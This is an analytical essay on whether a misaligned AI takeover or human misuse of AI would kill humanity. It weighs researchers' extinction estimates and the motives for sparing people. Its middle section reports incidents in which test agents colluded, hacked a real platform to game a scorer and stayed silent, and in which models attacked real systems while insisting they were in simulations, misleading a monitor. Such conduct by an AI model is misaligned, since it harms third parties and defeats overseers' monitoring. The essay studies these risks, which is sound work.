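An AI that had seized effectively all power and cared nothing for people would probably kill them in the course of pursuing other goals. Nate Soares told Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Some researchers who doubt that an AI takeover would end in extinction agree, but they also doubt that the AI would be completely indifferent. They think even faint concern for people might be enough to save them.

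### How an indifferent AI could kill everyone

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the main danger in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). A powerful AI's growing industry might boil the oceans, strip the living world for materials or take the whole planet apart, and an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to slow down for them.

An AI might also kill people earlier, to make its takeover safer. A system only slightly cleverer than humanity faces the risk that people will launch missiles, sabotage its equipment or build a rival AI. One participant in the online discussion of Greenblatt's notes thought this was by far the most plausible route to extinction. Once an AI had enough robots to do without people, killing them with an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. The participant added that, unlike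 an AI, the leaders of human coups generally need people to rule over, which is close to the self-interest argument.

Greenblatt replied that rulers sometimes need very few citizens, as when most wealth comes from minerals, but that coups are still surprisingly bloodless. Mass killing provokes a response and makes events harder to predict, so an AI that could build up power gradually might do better without it. The AI might also want human allies for a while. Once it was secure, killing people would hardly improve its position. This is a good reason to think a takeover could succeed without many deaths, but not a reason to think people would survive the industrial expansion that might follow.

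### What it would cost to spare people

An AI that wanted to expand without killing everyone could first build shelters and move people into them. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, a delay would put some distant galaxies out of the AI's reach, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything it could eventually use. Leaving the Earth habitable would mean giving up more than building shelters would, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth.

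In the discussion of Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill similarly estimates that present-day civilization needs about one part in 10 trillion of the resources in the solar system alone, and notes that humanity could survive on a small fraction of that. Deliberately killing everyone would be wasteful if the AI could take power without doing so.

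Keeping people alive would take so few resources that almost any motive might be enough. Training might leave an AI with a little real concern for people. MacAskill also suggests nostalgia, scientific curiosity and promises as motives. An AI might, for example, have promised safety to the people who helped it take over. Nobody could enforce that promise afterwards, so it would protect them only if the AI valued keeping its word or wanted a reputation for doing so.

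Trade is another possible motive. The AI might expect to meet aliens who would pay for living humans. Some researchers also take seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate predict each other's behaviour and act as if they had made a deal. If reality has many branches, as some interpretations of physics hold, humans in a branch where alignment succeeded might devote some resources to a misaligned AI's goals, on the assumption that such AIs spare people in their own branches. Greenblatt said in the discussion that trade accounted for perhaps 60 percent of his confidence that an AI would want to keep people alive, and kindness for the other 40 percent. He thought each motive was more likely than not, so someone who dismissed trade entirely but shared his view of kindness would still expect the AI to care a little.

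An AI with only a very weak motive to keep people alive might save them in a shelter without saving the oceans or any other species. Survival on such terms would usually still be an existential catastrophe.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction and would kill, on average, about 50 percent of people now alive. He counts it as extinction if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if their minds are altered so drastically, without their informed consent, that they effectively become someone else, but not if they agree to have their minds copied into a computer.

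Most of his estimate depends on industrial expansion. He starts with an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, then allows a 20 percent chance that a slight motive will not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 percent chance that people are safe from the expansion.

He gives three main reasons why a slight motive to keep people alive might not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered a great deal to it, although an impatient AI would have less reason to attempt a long takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans. Several AIs might be racing one another, so any one of them would lose heavily by stopping to build shelters. Or the AI might never get around to it, much as people and organisations neglect easy tasks they consider very minor.

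Greenblatt also thinks there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AI cares much more about people, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on them, which would usually overcome those obstacles. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. After both adjustments, he estimates a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

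Greenblatt adds a 4 percent chance of extinction because the AI actively wants to do something to people that would kill them. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI might acquire an odd preference about them, such as wanting to rewire every human brain to approve of the AI. He thinks this is unlikely, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on ones less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

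The takeover itself adds about another 5 percentage points to the risk. Slight concern for people would do little to protect them during a takeover, because killing them might noticeably improve the AI's chance of winning. Together the three causes give a risk of about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of takeovers, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, which brings expected deaths to about half of humanity.

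Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but his calculation is still useful because it shows that the most important guess is whether an AI would care even slightly about people. Greenblatt put the chance at 85 percent. A commenter who accepted the calculation's general structure put it at no more than 10 to 15 percent, reasoning that developers who could make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover too. With 12 percent instead of 85 percent in the first step, the chance that a slight motive saves people from the expansion falls from about 70 percent to about 10 percent.

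Greenblatt's figures weaken the self-interest argument but do not defeat it. In an earlier illustration, misuse carried a 0.4 percent risk of extinction, while an AI takeover had a 5 percent chance of happening and, if it happened, a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Replacing that 50 percent with Greenblatt's 25 percent reduces the extinction risk from takeover from 2.5 percent to 1.25 percent, which is still about three times the risk from misuse. The two risks would be equal only if a takeover had an 8 percent chance of killing everyone.

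### Nearly everyone or hardly anyone

John Clark Levin, another researcher who has written about Greenblatt's notes, doubts that a takeover would kill a middling share of humanity. In 2026 he gave a 29 percent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone or leave a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that it would kill between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it would kill fewer than 1 percent. These figures also cover futures without a takeover. If a takeover does happen, he expects about 89 percent of people to die, which is the average if the first two outcomes are the takeovers and half of humanity dies in the second.

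Levin expects people to fight back if they see the oceans starting to boil. Either they stop the AI before it is too strong or it exterminates them to end the threat. He also thinks societies limit the damage from a disaster until their defences fail, and then suffer far more. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic, for example, but many more patients die once they are overwhelmed. Most aircraft accidents similarly kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

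The aircraft comparison is loose, as Levin acknowledges. Passengers on a plane are all in the same crash, whereas people are spread across a planet, and the Black Death killed many Europeans but left many alive. His argument about resistance is stronger, but it does not apply to an AI that disarms everyone before its industry becomes dangerous. Levin thinks few AIs would both do that and care about people just enough to spare some while killing billions.

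He disagrees with Greenblatt about both the average death rate in a takeover and how the possible death rates are distributed. An average of 50 percent could mean that a typical takeover kills half of humanity, or that there is an even chance that everyone dies or nobody does. In the discussion of Hutchinson's essay, a commenter who mostly agreed with MacAskill thought a death rate below 5 percent or above 95 percent was more plausible than one around 35 percent, even in a very violent takeover.

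MacAskill is more hopeful about the species. On 20 May 2026 he wrote that humanity survives in most worlds where AI disempowers it. Asked to explain six days later, he put the chance of the species continuing past 2100, given disempowerment, at over 50 percent and maybe 80 percent or more. His estimate isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 75 percent chance of avoiding extinction, because Greenblatt considers the 300 years after a hostile seizure of power. MacAskill looks only as far as 2100 and thinks that in most cases of disempowerment, people in general will feel fairly content with it.

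An older forecast, made in 2023 by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gave similar odds. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11 percent, which suggests even odds of mass death after a takeover. The ratio is rough, because the second figure counts only deaths within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, while the first includes later takeovers. Christiano warned readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and he published them before there was much evidence about the ways capable AI agents misbehave.

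### Whether a slight preference would buy anything

Even a tiny share of the resources an AI could acquire can be worth a lot to it. If keeping people alive means giving up a billionth of the galaxies the AI could reach, that may be at least one whole galaxy. An AI that valued humanity's survival as much as a thousandth of a galaxy would prefer that people lived, all else being equal, but it would still kill them to get the galaxy.

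One critic of Greenblatt's notes thought that an AI with a slight preference for keeping people alive would not, by default, use any resources on it. In the critic's analogy, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents does not spend 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. They buy only peaches, unless they want variety or get tired of peaches. The critic thought a slight preference would save people only if something else in the AI's motives gave it weight.

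Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources however much that billionth could buy. He thought such caring was fairly natural, since even people with strongly utilitarian views would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But he agreed that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour people over anything else it could make from the same atoms.

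Given the critic's distinction, the small share of resources needed to keep people alive supports optimism only about the kind of AI Greenblatt describes. An AI that cares about absolute gains would give up more by sparing people because the universe is so large. Another participant estimated that the matter needed to support one person, if turned into advanced computing hardware, could do as much computation in a second as all existing computers could do in about 3 billion years.

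In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare the Earth's sunlight to asking a billionaire for money. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that share of the light to leave a gap for the Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault does not give $77 to anyone who asks.

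The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks wealth alone makes an agent generous. It is less convincing as a reply to Greenblatt, because most people who would refuse a stranger $77 would never kill someone for $77. An AI would have to share that reluctance to kill, however, and its wealth gives no reason to expect that it would.

Soares replied to Greenblatt that even if an AI had a weak preference about humans, training would probably have distorted it, and the people alive today would probably not satisfy it best. An AI that liked grateful humans, for instance, might prefer to make new ones who were easier to please. The critic who used the fruit example agreed that if tiny preferences matter, strange ones matter too. The AI might have a slight desire to restore the Earth's ecosystems or make the planet beautiful, and act on that without keeping anyone alive.

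Greenblatt suggested that restraint comes naturally by asking what humans would do if they met aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet. He doubted that humans would do anything as bad as killing them. Sceptics replied that humans might well override the aliens' wishes if they found the aliens' culture horrifying, or turn them into software to save resources. They also objected that humans are only one example, and that a mind with a different origin might not share humans' respect for other creatures.

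Soares had even less confidence in trade. He thought a plan to keep copies of people for sale to aliens was too specific to be likely, and that most versions of it would involve something people would call death. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky do not claim complete certainty, but they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". Soares also acknowledged that some researchers think survival is likely. He stressed that he and Greenblatt agree that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave any surviving humans in something like a zoo.

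### What current models want when they misbehave

All these predictions depend on what goals a misaligned AI would have. Hutchinson notes that ten years ago it seemed plausible that an AI would fail to understand human goals at all. Language models can now often work out what someone wants from a short, vague request, and when their goals differ from ours, the difference is usually easy to understand. For example, a model might cheat in order to finish a task, which is very different from suddenly developing the goal of filling the universe with paperclips.

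Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, goes further in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. He argues that current models show "bounded misalignment". A model that fails at a task may exploit the literal wording of its instructions or break an obvious rule in order to succeed, but it generally does not pretend to work on the task while pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak concludes that developers can use one model to monitor another, because two models with different instructions will not collude. He offers no precise definition or proof, and he says the pattern may not last as models become more capable.

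Barak published the essay on 13 July 2026, the same day that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, locked out the last of a large group of OpenAI agents that had broken into its systems. Greenblatt and two members of the evaluation group METR investigated the agents' motives and reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

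OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in which many tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have had perfect scores without attacking anyone.

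Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 aimed to get information about the scorer or access to it, 89 aimed to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 aimed to help other agents. An agent could have more than one motive. An AI model sorted the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. All the common motives were related to the test, so this part of the evidence supports Barak.

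The agents' cooperation fits his account less well. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how to cheat. The agents had different tasks but still worked together on a project that their instructions ruled out. According to one researcher, their training had included cooperation in certain cases, which might explain this. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans or otherwise reporting the misconduct, and none of those agents did so. None of the agents had been assigned as a monitor, so their silence does not prove that a monitor would have joined them, but it is a reason to doubt that different instructions are enough to keep models from colluding.

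In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of four narrower incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the exercises had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. It blamed recklessness and a bias toward interpreting evidence in whatever way let the models continue.

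In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Researchers restarted the model from points in the record and made the signs that the environment was real clearer. It acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but usually continued when researchers reran that part of the exercise.

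These incidents also show that an AI monitor can fail without colluding with the AI it monitors. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because the model's written claims about a simulation had misled it. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left its actions, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

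### From these incidents to an AI that could take over

A goal can stay close to an assigned task and still give the AI no reason to keep people alive. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI, for example, might have received its goal as an ordinary request. If Barak is right, real misaligned goals are less random than the stock examples suggest, but that does not make them safer. Human survival depends on whether the AI also gives some weight to people who are in its way.

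The OpenAI agents apparently gave ethical concerns a little weight. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, another agent refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. Another continued its intrusion but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, citing the ethical risk.

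The third agent gave up very little by holding back, and in Greenblatt's scenario an AI would also give up very little by sparing humanity. The agent's restraint is therefore some evidence that training can produce the sort of faint concern he describes. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only a few cases, and the agent was choosing whether to disrupt a company's computers rather than whether to let people live.

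None of these models could have taken over the world, so nobody has seen what they would do if they could. An AI with a hidden long-term goal could also look like one that only wanted to complete its tasks. Barak replies that current models can already carry out long plans. One OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture, and a summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages. If scheming came naturally to models this capable, he would expect signs of it by now. His argument is a reasonable answer to people who think today's models are already scheming, but much less reassuring about systems that are better at planning and concealment. Barak himself says scheming might emerge later, and he wants developers to look for it throughout training.

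Even with complete records, it is hard to establish what a model's goals are. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. By September, the company had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the model's own statements. Its pre-release testing had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of their evidence. They did not catch it lying but could not be sure it had been honest.

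The incidents also don't establish how later models will behave, because training can change behaviour considerably. Anthropic simulated its own worst incident and found that Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack that Anthropic also built, none of its released models carried out the attack, but a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring carried it out in 38 percent of runs.

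Biased reasoning is a particular problem for the hope that an AI will spare people because it cares slightly about them. Levin argues that forecasts of survival assume the AI will calmly weigh pros and cons, whereas misbehaving models have often been irrational. Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to treat the people it could harm as unreal. A far more powerful AI might care slightly about humanity and make the same mistake, or persuade itself that people in its way were already doomed. Greenblatt allows a 20 percent chance that a slight motive will fail. If mistakes of this kind raised that to 50 percent, the chance that such a motive saves people from industrial expansion would fall from about 70 percent to about 43 percent, even though sparing them would take as few resources as before.

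## Would people who misuse AI keep humanity alive?

If even slight concern for people might lead a misaligned AI to spare them, humans who misuse AI should be much more likely to do so, since almost everyone has family, ambitions or some other reason to want humanity to continue. But a few people have no such reason, others could kill everyone by mistake, and some of the usual reasons for keeping people alive may disappear once machines can do people's work.

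### What people have misused AI for so far

AI companies regularly publish reports on customers they have caught and banned, many of whom wanted money. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered ten cases, including deceptive employment schemes and a likely scam from Cambodia. In August, Anthropic (2025) described a shop for stolen payment cards, a romance-scam bot and a service that made false identities. In October, OpenAI wrote about a crime network, apparently also in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to do its existing work faster and with fewer errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that sent a golf-themed reply to a stranger on Facebook, the kind of friendly approach that can begin a long confidence trick.

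Other misusers served governments or political causes. The 2025 reports describe covert influence campaigns that may have come from Russia and Iran, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance, biological misuse and conventional weapons development. According to CyberScoop, one was a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations. According to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), an operation linked to Iran used Claude to help target US naval forces.

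Nearly all these aims require living people. A fraudster needs victims with savings, a propagandist needs readers, and a spy needs a government that will pay for secrets. Whoever wanted to target the ships presumably hoped their own side would survive the fight. The biological cases are harder to interpret, since a request for help with a pathogen could come from a state weapons programme, a careless enthusiast or someone who wants millions dead.

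This record fits the claim that typical misusers don't want to end humanity, but it provides very little evidence about rare exceptions. In one study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse. Even if none of the people behind them wanted humanity dead, and they were a random sample of all misusers, the true share who did could still be as high as about 1 in 280, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a share above one in a million would require about three million accounts without a single exception.

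The sample is also far from random. Someone planning mass murder has good reason to hide it, and if they spread the work across several companies' models, each company sees only part of it. More importantly, nobody could yet have used these models to kill everyone, so anyone who wanted to had little to gain by asking. Fraud is common in the reports partly because AI is already good at writing persuasive messages.

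### People who would destroy the world

Most violent people would not want humanity to end. The philosopher Émile Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that terrorists usually have political goals that depend on humanity's survival. The Irish Republican Army wanted Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom, and destroying global society would have defeated its purpose. North Korea's leaders might dream of ruling the world, but a nuclear winter would make it harder for them to control large territories. Such people can be ready to kill, and even to die, for something they expect others to enjoy afterwards.

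Someone who deliberately caused extinction would have to accept their own death and want everybody else to die too. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres argues that this rules out most states and political terrorists, including most suicide bombers, who usually sacrifice themselves so that their group can survive. It less clearly rules out people like the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999. They killed 13 people and planted propane bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres thinks they would have pressed a button that destroyed the world. That is a guess, because people who hate their schoolmates may not hate the whole species, though one person who did would be enough to cause extinction.

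Many people with enormously destructive plans intend to leave survivors. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes between the goals of killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. Many dangerous people ultimately want only one of these. Ted Kaczynski, who mailed bombs to scientists and businessmen, wanted industrial civilization to collapse but did not want humanity to die out. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) mentions RISE, an environmental group that planned to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries.

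Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to set off an apocalyptic war and emerge from it as a new Christ. The cult tried to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Governments with nuclear arsenals could have done far more damage but have lacked the will to use their power fully, which Aum came close to having. Asahara's case also shows that self-interest does little to deter someone who expects a glorious future after the catastrophe.

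Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three beliefs that could lead a group to seek the end of humanity or civilization. Its members might think that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one, that humans are a disease and the rest of nature needs saving from them, or that ending human life is the surest way to end suffering. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the third belief. There is a little more evidence of the second. In 1989, an article in a radical environmentalist journal called for research on a virus that would kill only humans.

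In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly as a result. He expects such people to exist because human characters and circumstances vary so widely that almost any self-defeating act will appeal to someone. They might act out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this and that no threat of punishment would stop them. In a world of eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000.

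Most of those 8,000 people might still be appalled by extinction. Bostrom counts an event as devastating civilization if it kills at least 15 percent of people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He also considers technologies that would let hundreds of people each destroy a city and together reach that threshold. Someone who would destroy one city out of revenge might belong to the residual without wanting to kill everyone. So the number who want extinction must be smaller, perhaps much smaller, but nobody has measured it.

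The exceptions matter most for extinction, because permanent tyranny does not require such unusual desires. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that counting lasting totalitarian rule as an existential catastrophe would greatly expand the list of possible culprits.

### How access changes the answer

Let q be the chance that one actor with access to a sufficiently powerful AI both wants extinction and achieves it. If there are n such actors and their choices and chances of success are independent, the chance that none of them causes extinction is (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one does is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^n.

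If q is 1 in 1,000, the risk of extinction is about 1 percent with ten actors, 50 percent with about 700, and nearly 100 percent with 10,000.

| Actors with access | Risk if q is 1 in 1,000 | Risk if q is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

The figures are illustrations, and q covers the whole period in which the actors have access.

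The formula also shows why the world's survival so far provides little reassurance. If about 100 actors have had the power to destroy civilization in recent decades, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, there was a 90 percent chance that none would. With 10,000 such actors, the same q would make extinction nearly certain. A much lower q would fit the record slightly better, but 100 actors are too few to distinguish clearly between the two rates.

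The results for large groups depend heavily on the actors being independent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that nobody can cause extinction with the available AI, and that otherwise each actor independently has a 2 in 1,000 chance of using it to kill everyone. The average q is still 1 in 1,000. Ten actors still create a risk of about 1 percent, but the risk from 10,000 actors is now 50 percent instead of nearly 100, because they all fail if the AI cannot cause extinction. A strong defence against engineered diseases would have a similar effect, since it would stop every attacker who relied on disease.

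Actors can also influence one another. Bostrom expects a spectacular attack with a new weapon to draw other people's attention to the idea. A failed attempt to cause human extinction, or a smaller attack that killed millions, might raise q for everyone who still had the means to try.

### What keeps the chance low

One reason q might be low is that few people want human extinction and few could cause it. Suppose that one person in a million wants everyone dead, and that such a person with access to AI would succeed one time in a hundred. Then q is 1 in 100 million. If a million people had access, the risk of extinction would be about 1 percent, but if a billion had it, extinction would be nearly certain. Rarity therefore gives little protection when very large numbers of people have access, unless success is close to impossible.

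The need for accomplices is another protection. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that at least a handful of people among eight billion almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, because of severe mental illness, personal trauma or a strange private philosophy. But one person acting alone would find it much harder to cause existential harm than a group would. Members of a group usually have to share an aim, and far fewer ideologies than private delusions could lead to extinction. Anyone who tries to recruit helpers also risks approaching someone who calls the police.

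AI could weaken this protection by taking the place of accomplices. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has concluded that AI has already removed the skill advantage state-backed hackers had over lone criminals. In its study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic similarly found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they orchestrated their operations rather than for their technical skill. These findings may not apply to biology, because growing a pathogen still requires equipment, materials and practical experience. But they do weaken the idea that only competent people, who seldom want extinction, could cause it, since a person with enough help from AI would not need to be particularly competent.

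The strongest protection at present is probably the difficulty of causing existential harm. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman judged terrorists extremely unlikely to do so in the near to medium term. They thought an attack would require far more expertise and resources than terrorist groups typically have, though they warned that AI might lower these barriers considerably. Bostrom imagines barriers so low that five people with modest skills could spend a year making a biological agent that would kill billions after a single release. He thinks civilization would then probably last only a few years unless policing were much better than it is today. Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

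Even Bostrom's imaginary agent might leave survivors, and killing them could be the hardest part. But someone who wants everyone dead, unlike a would-be ruler, doesn't need an AI that obeys for years. They could build or release an AI without safeguards and hope that it turned on humanity, a possibility that Kallenborn and Ackerman also consider. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the difficulty of controlling AI to defeat a would-be ruler's plans, but the same difficulty could help someone who wants extinction. The resulting extinction would involve both deliberate misuse and a misaligned AI.

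Sabotage might be easier still. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and an extremist inside NASA who disables the mission to deflect it. The extremist would need only well-timed access to the mission, not a weapon capable of killing everyone. Someone could similarly remove the safeguards around a powerful AI. But these plans work only if another danger is already close to killing everyone and the defenders have no time to repair the damage or try something else.

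Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with such aims, the "apocalyptic residual", would cut the risk from easily available weapons of mass destruction by only about 5 to 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a new weapon. Suppose the number could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Then 10,000 willing attackers would certainly be enough, and 5,000 would still have a 92 percent chance of being enough.

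If a single attacker is enough, the benefit of lowering q depends on how many people have the weapon. Halving q from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 reduces the risk from about 1 percent to 0.5 percent with ten actors, but only from 99.995 percent to 99.3 percent with 10,000. Bostrom therefore sees some value in screening people while a technology is new and only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Ćirković, of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, proposes deradicalisation programmes to shrink the residual. Once many people had access, these programmes would have to reach almost everyone in the residual to make much difference.

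### Killing everyone by mistake

People who want to live could still destroy the world by accident. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres imagines 500 people who each have a button that would destroy civilization and a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it accidentally. The chance of disaster would be 99 percent each decade, even if all 500 loved life and humanity. Torres suspects that far more people could destroy the world by accident than would do it on purpose, and sees no apparent connection between moral character and the ability to avoid mistakes.

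People who want to survive may also take risks because they fear somebody else. Bostrom imagines two nuclear powers that each believe whoever attacks first will escape almost unharmed. Both want to live, but fear of the other's attack could push either into striking. They might also be wrong about escaping. Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility that smoke from burning cities would cause a nuclear winter. Even without a war, weapons can do more damage than their makers intend. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists had also calculated that the first atomic explosion, in 1945, would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were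 right. An AI-designed weapon that copied itself could be harder to predict than either bomb, though the RAND study of familiar weapons suggests that an accident would probably leave survivors.

### When a ruler no longer needs people

A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that the main difference between the two kinds of takeover is that a human needs the support of many others to dominate humanity. Every ruler so far has needed that support, but enough robots and obedient AI would remove that need.

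This is why another commenter thought Hitler might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced people with AIs. He might have spared a large population of people he considered racially pure, but they would have had so little power compared with him that the commenter saw little ethical difference between that outcome and extinction. The commenter also anticipated the defence that even brutal conquerors are mostly indifferent to human life rather than wanting people dead. But people fear an AI that makes paperclips because it is indifferent to human life.

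If Hitler killed 95 percent of today's population, about 400 million people would remain, far more than the species needs to continue. The commenter's opponent, who had argued that people mostly want things from other people, thought this outcome extremely different from extinction because a terrible society might still change. That leaves open whether it could change under such a powerful ruler, and what life there would be like. Even a ruler chosen for his cruelty had a reason to keep some people alive, but that reason was his racial ideology, and selfishness alone might have led him to keep fewer.

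The commenter who cited Hitler also doubted that people ever reach a point where their basic needs are met and they turn to other things. Many people now consider air conditioning a necessity, which nobody would have done two hundred years ago, and a billionaire may feel the same way about having staff to clean a mansion. Economists often represent this pattern with a logarithmic function, in which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Extra wealth then adds less satisfaction the richer a person is, but it always adds some, so a purely selfish ruler would always gain a little by taking what other people live on.

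On that model, however, the gain could be tiny. Greenblatt estimates that an AI could spare humanity by giving up less than a billionth of the resources it might eventually use. If a human ruler who already had everything else took that last billionth, it would add about one 700-millionth of the satisfaction of doubling their wealth. Even a very slight liking for humanity could outweigh this. A human is much more likely to have such a liking than a misaligned AI, because almost every human has grown up among people and cared about some of them. Sparing humanity would be a larger sacrifice for a ruler who could not leave the Earth and wanted the land for something else.

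The two commenters also disagreed about whether AI could replace people as company. One thought it could, and predicted that developers could train an AI to have more of whatever quality someone values in a companion, so AIs would be funnier, braver, more attractive and harder working than humans. This commenter rejected the word "simulation" for such companions, arguing that a mind made of silicon can be as real as one made of flesh. An uncaring dictator would then have good reason to replace human friends with better AI ones.

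The opponent conceded that this might be right, and saw hints of it in how people already used Claude and Character.AI, a service for talking with artificial characters. But the opponent guessed that the desire for human affection is so deep that most people would choose humans if they could. Experience with current chatbots can't settle the matter, because nobody has yet lived with excellent artificial companions and no other humans. A guess about most people also may not apply to someone who has seized control of the world. In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson notes that some humans may not care about extinction as such.

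Another reply is that many desires are about particular people, so even superb artificial companions would not satisfy them. A father wants his own daughter to live and would not accept a more charming replacement. Someone who has spent years hoping to humiliate a rival needs that rival to be there, and a nationalist wants glory for a nation that already exists. Such desires could give a ruler a reason to keep people alive after everyone's labour had lost its value. But they protect only the people the ruler happens to care about, and survival might be bad for some of them, such as the rival.

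### How many people each motive would protect

Someone who misuses AI to survive, rule or make money has very different needs before and after AI can do all the work.

| Motive | People needed while humans do the work | People needed once AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Farmers, doctors, engineers and their suppliers | Nobody else |
| Rule | Soldiers, officials, taxpayers and subjects | As many subjects as the ruler wants |
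| Profit | Workers, suppliers and customers | Perhaps a few other owners to trade with |

The wish to survive loses the most force as a reason to keep humanity alive, because a person could survive alone if machines did the work. This also removes one of the two conditions Torres set for deliberate extinction, that the person be suicidal. Someone who hated everyone else could kill the rest of humanity and live on with machines to look after them, and humanity would end when they died. Sparing a family and a few friends might not prevent extinction, if the species needs a few thousand people to recover.

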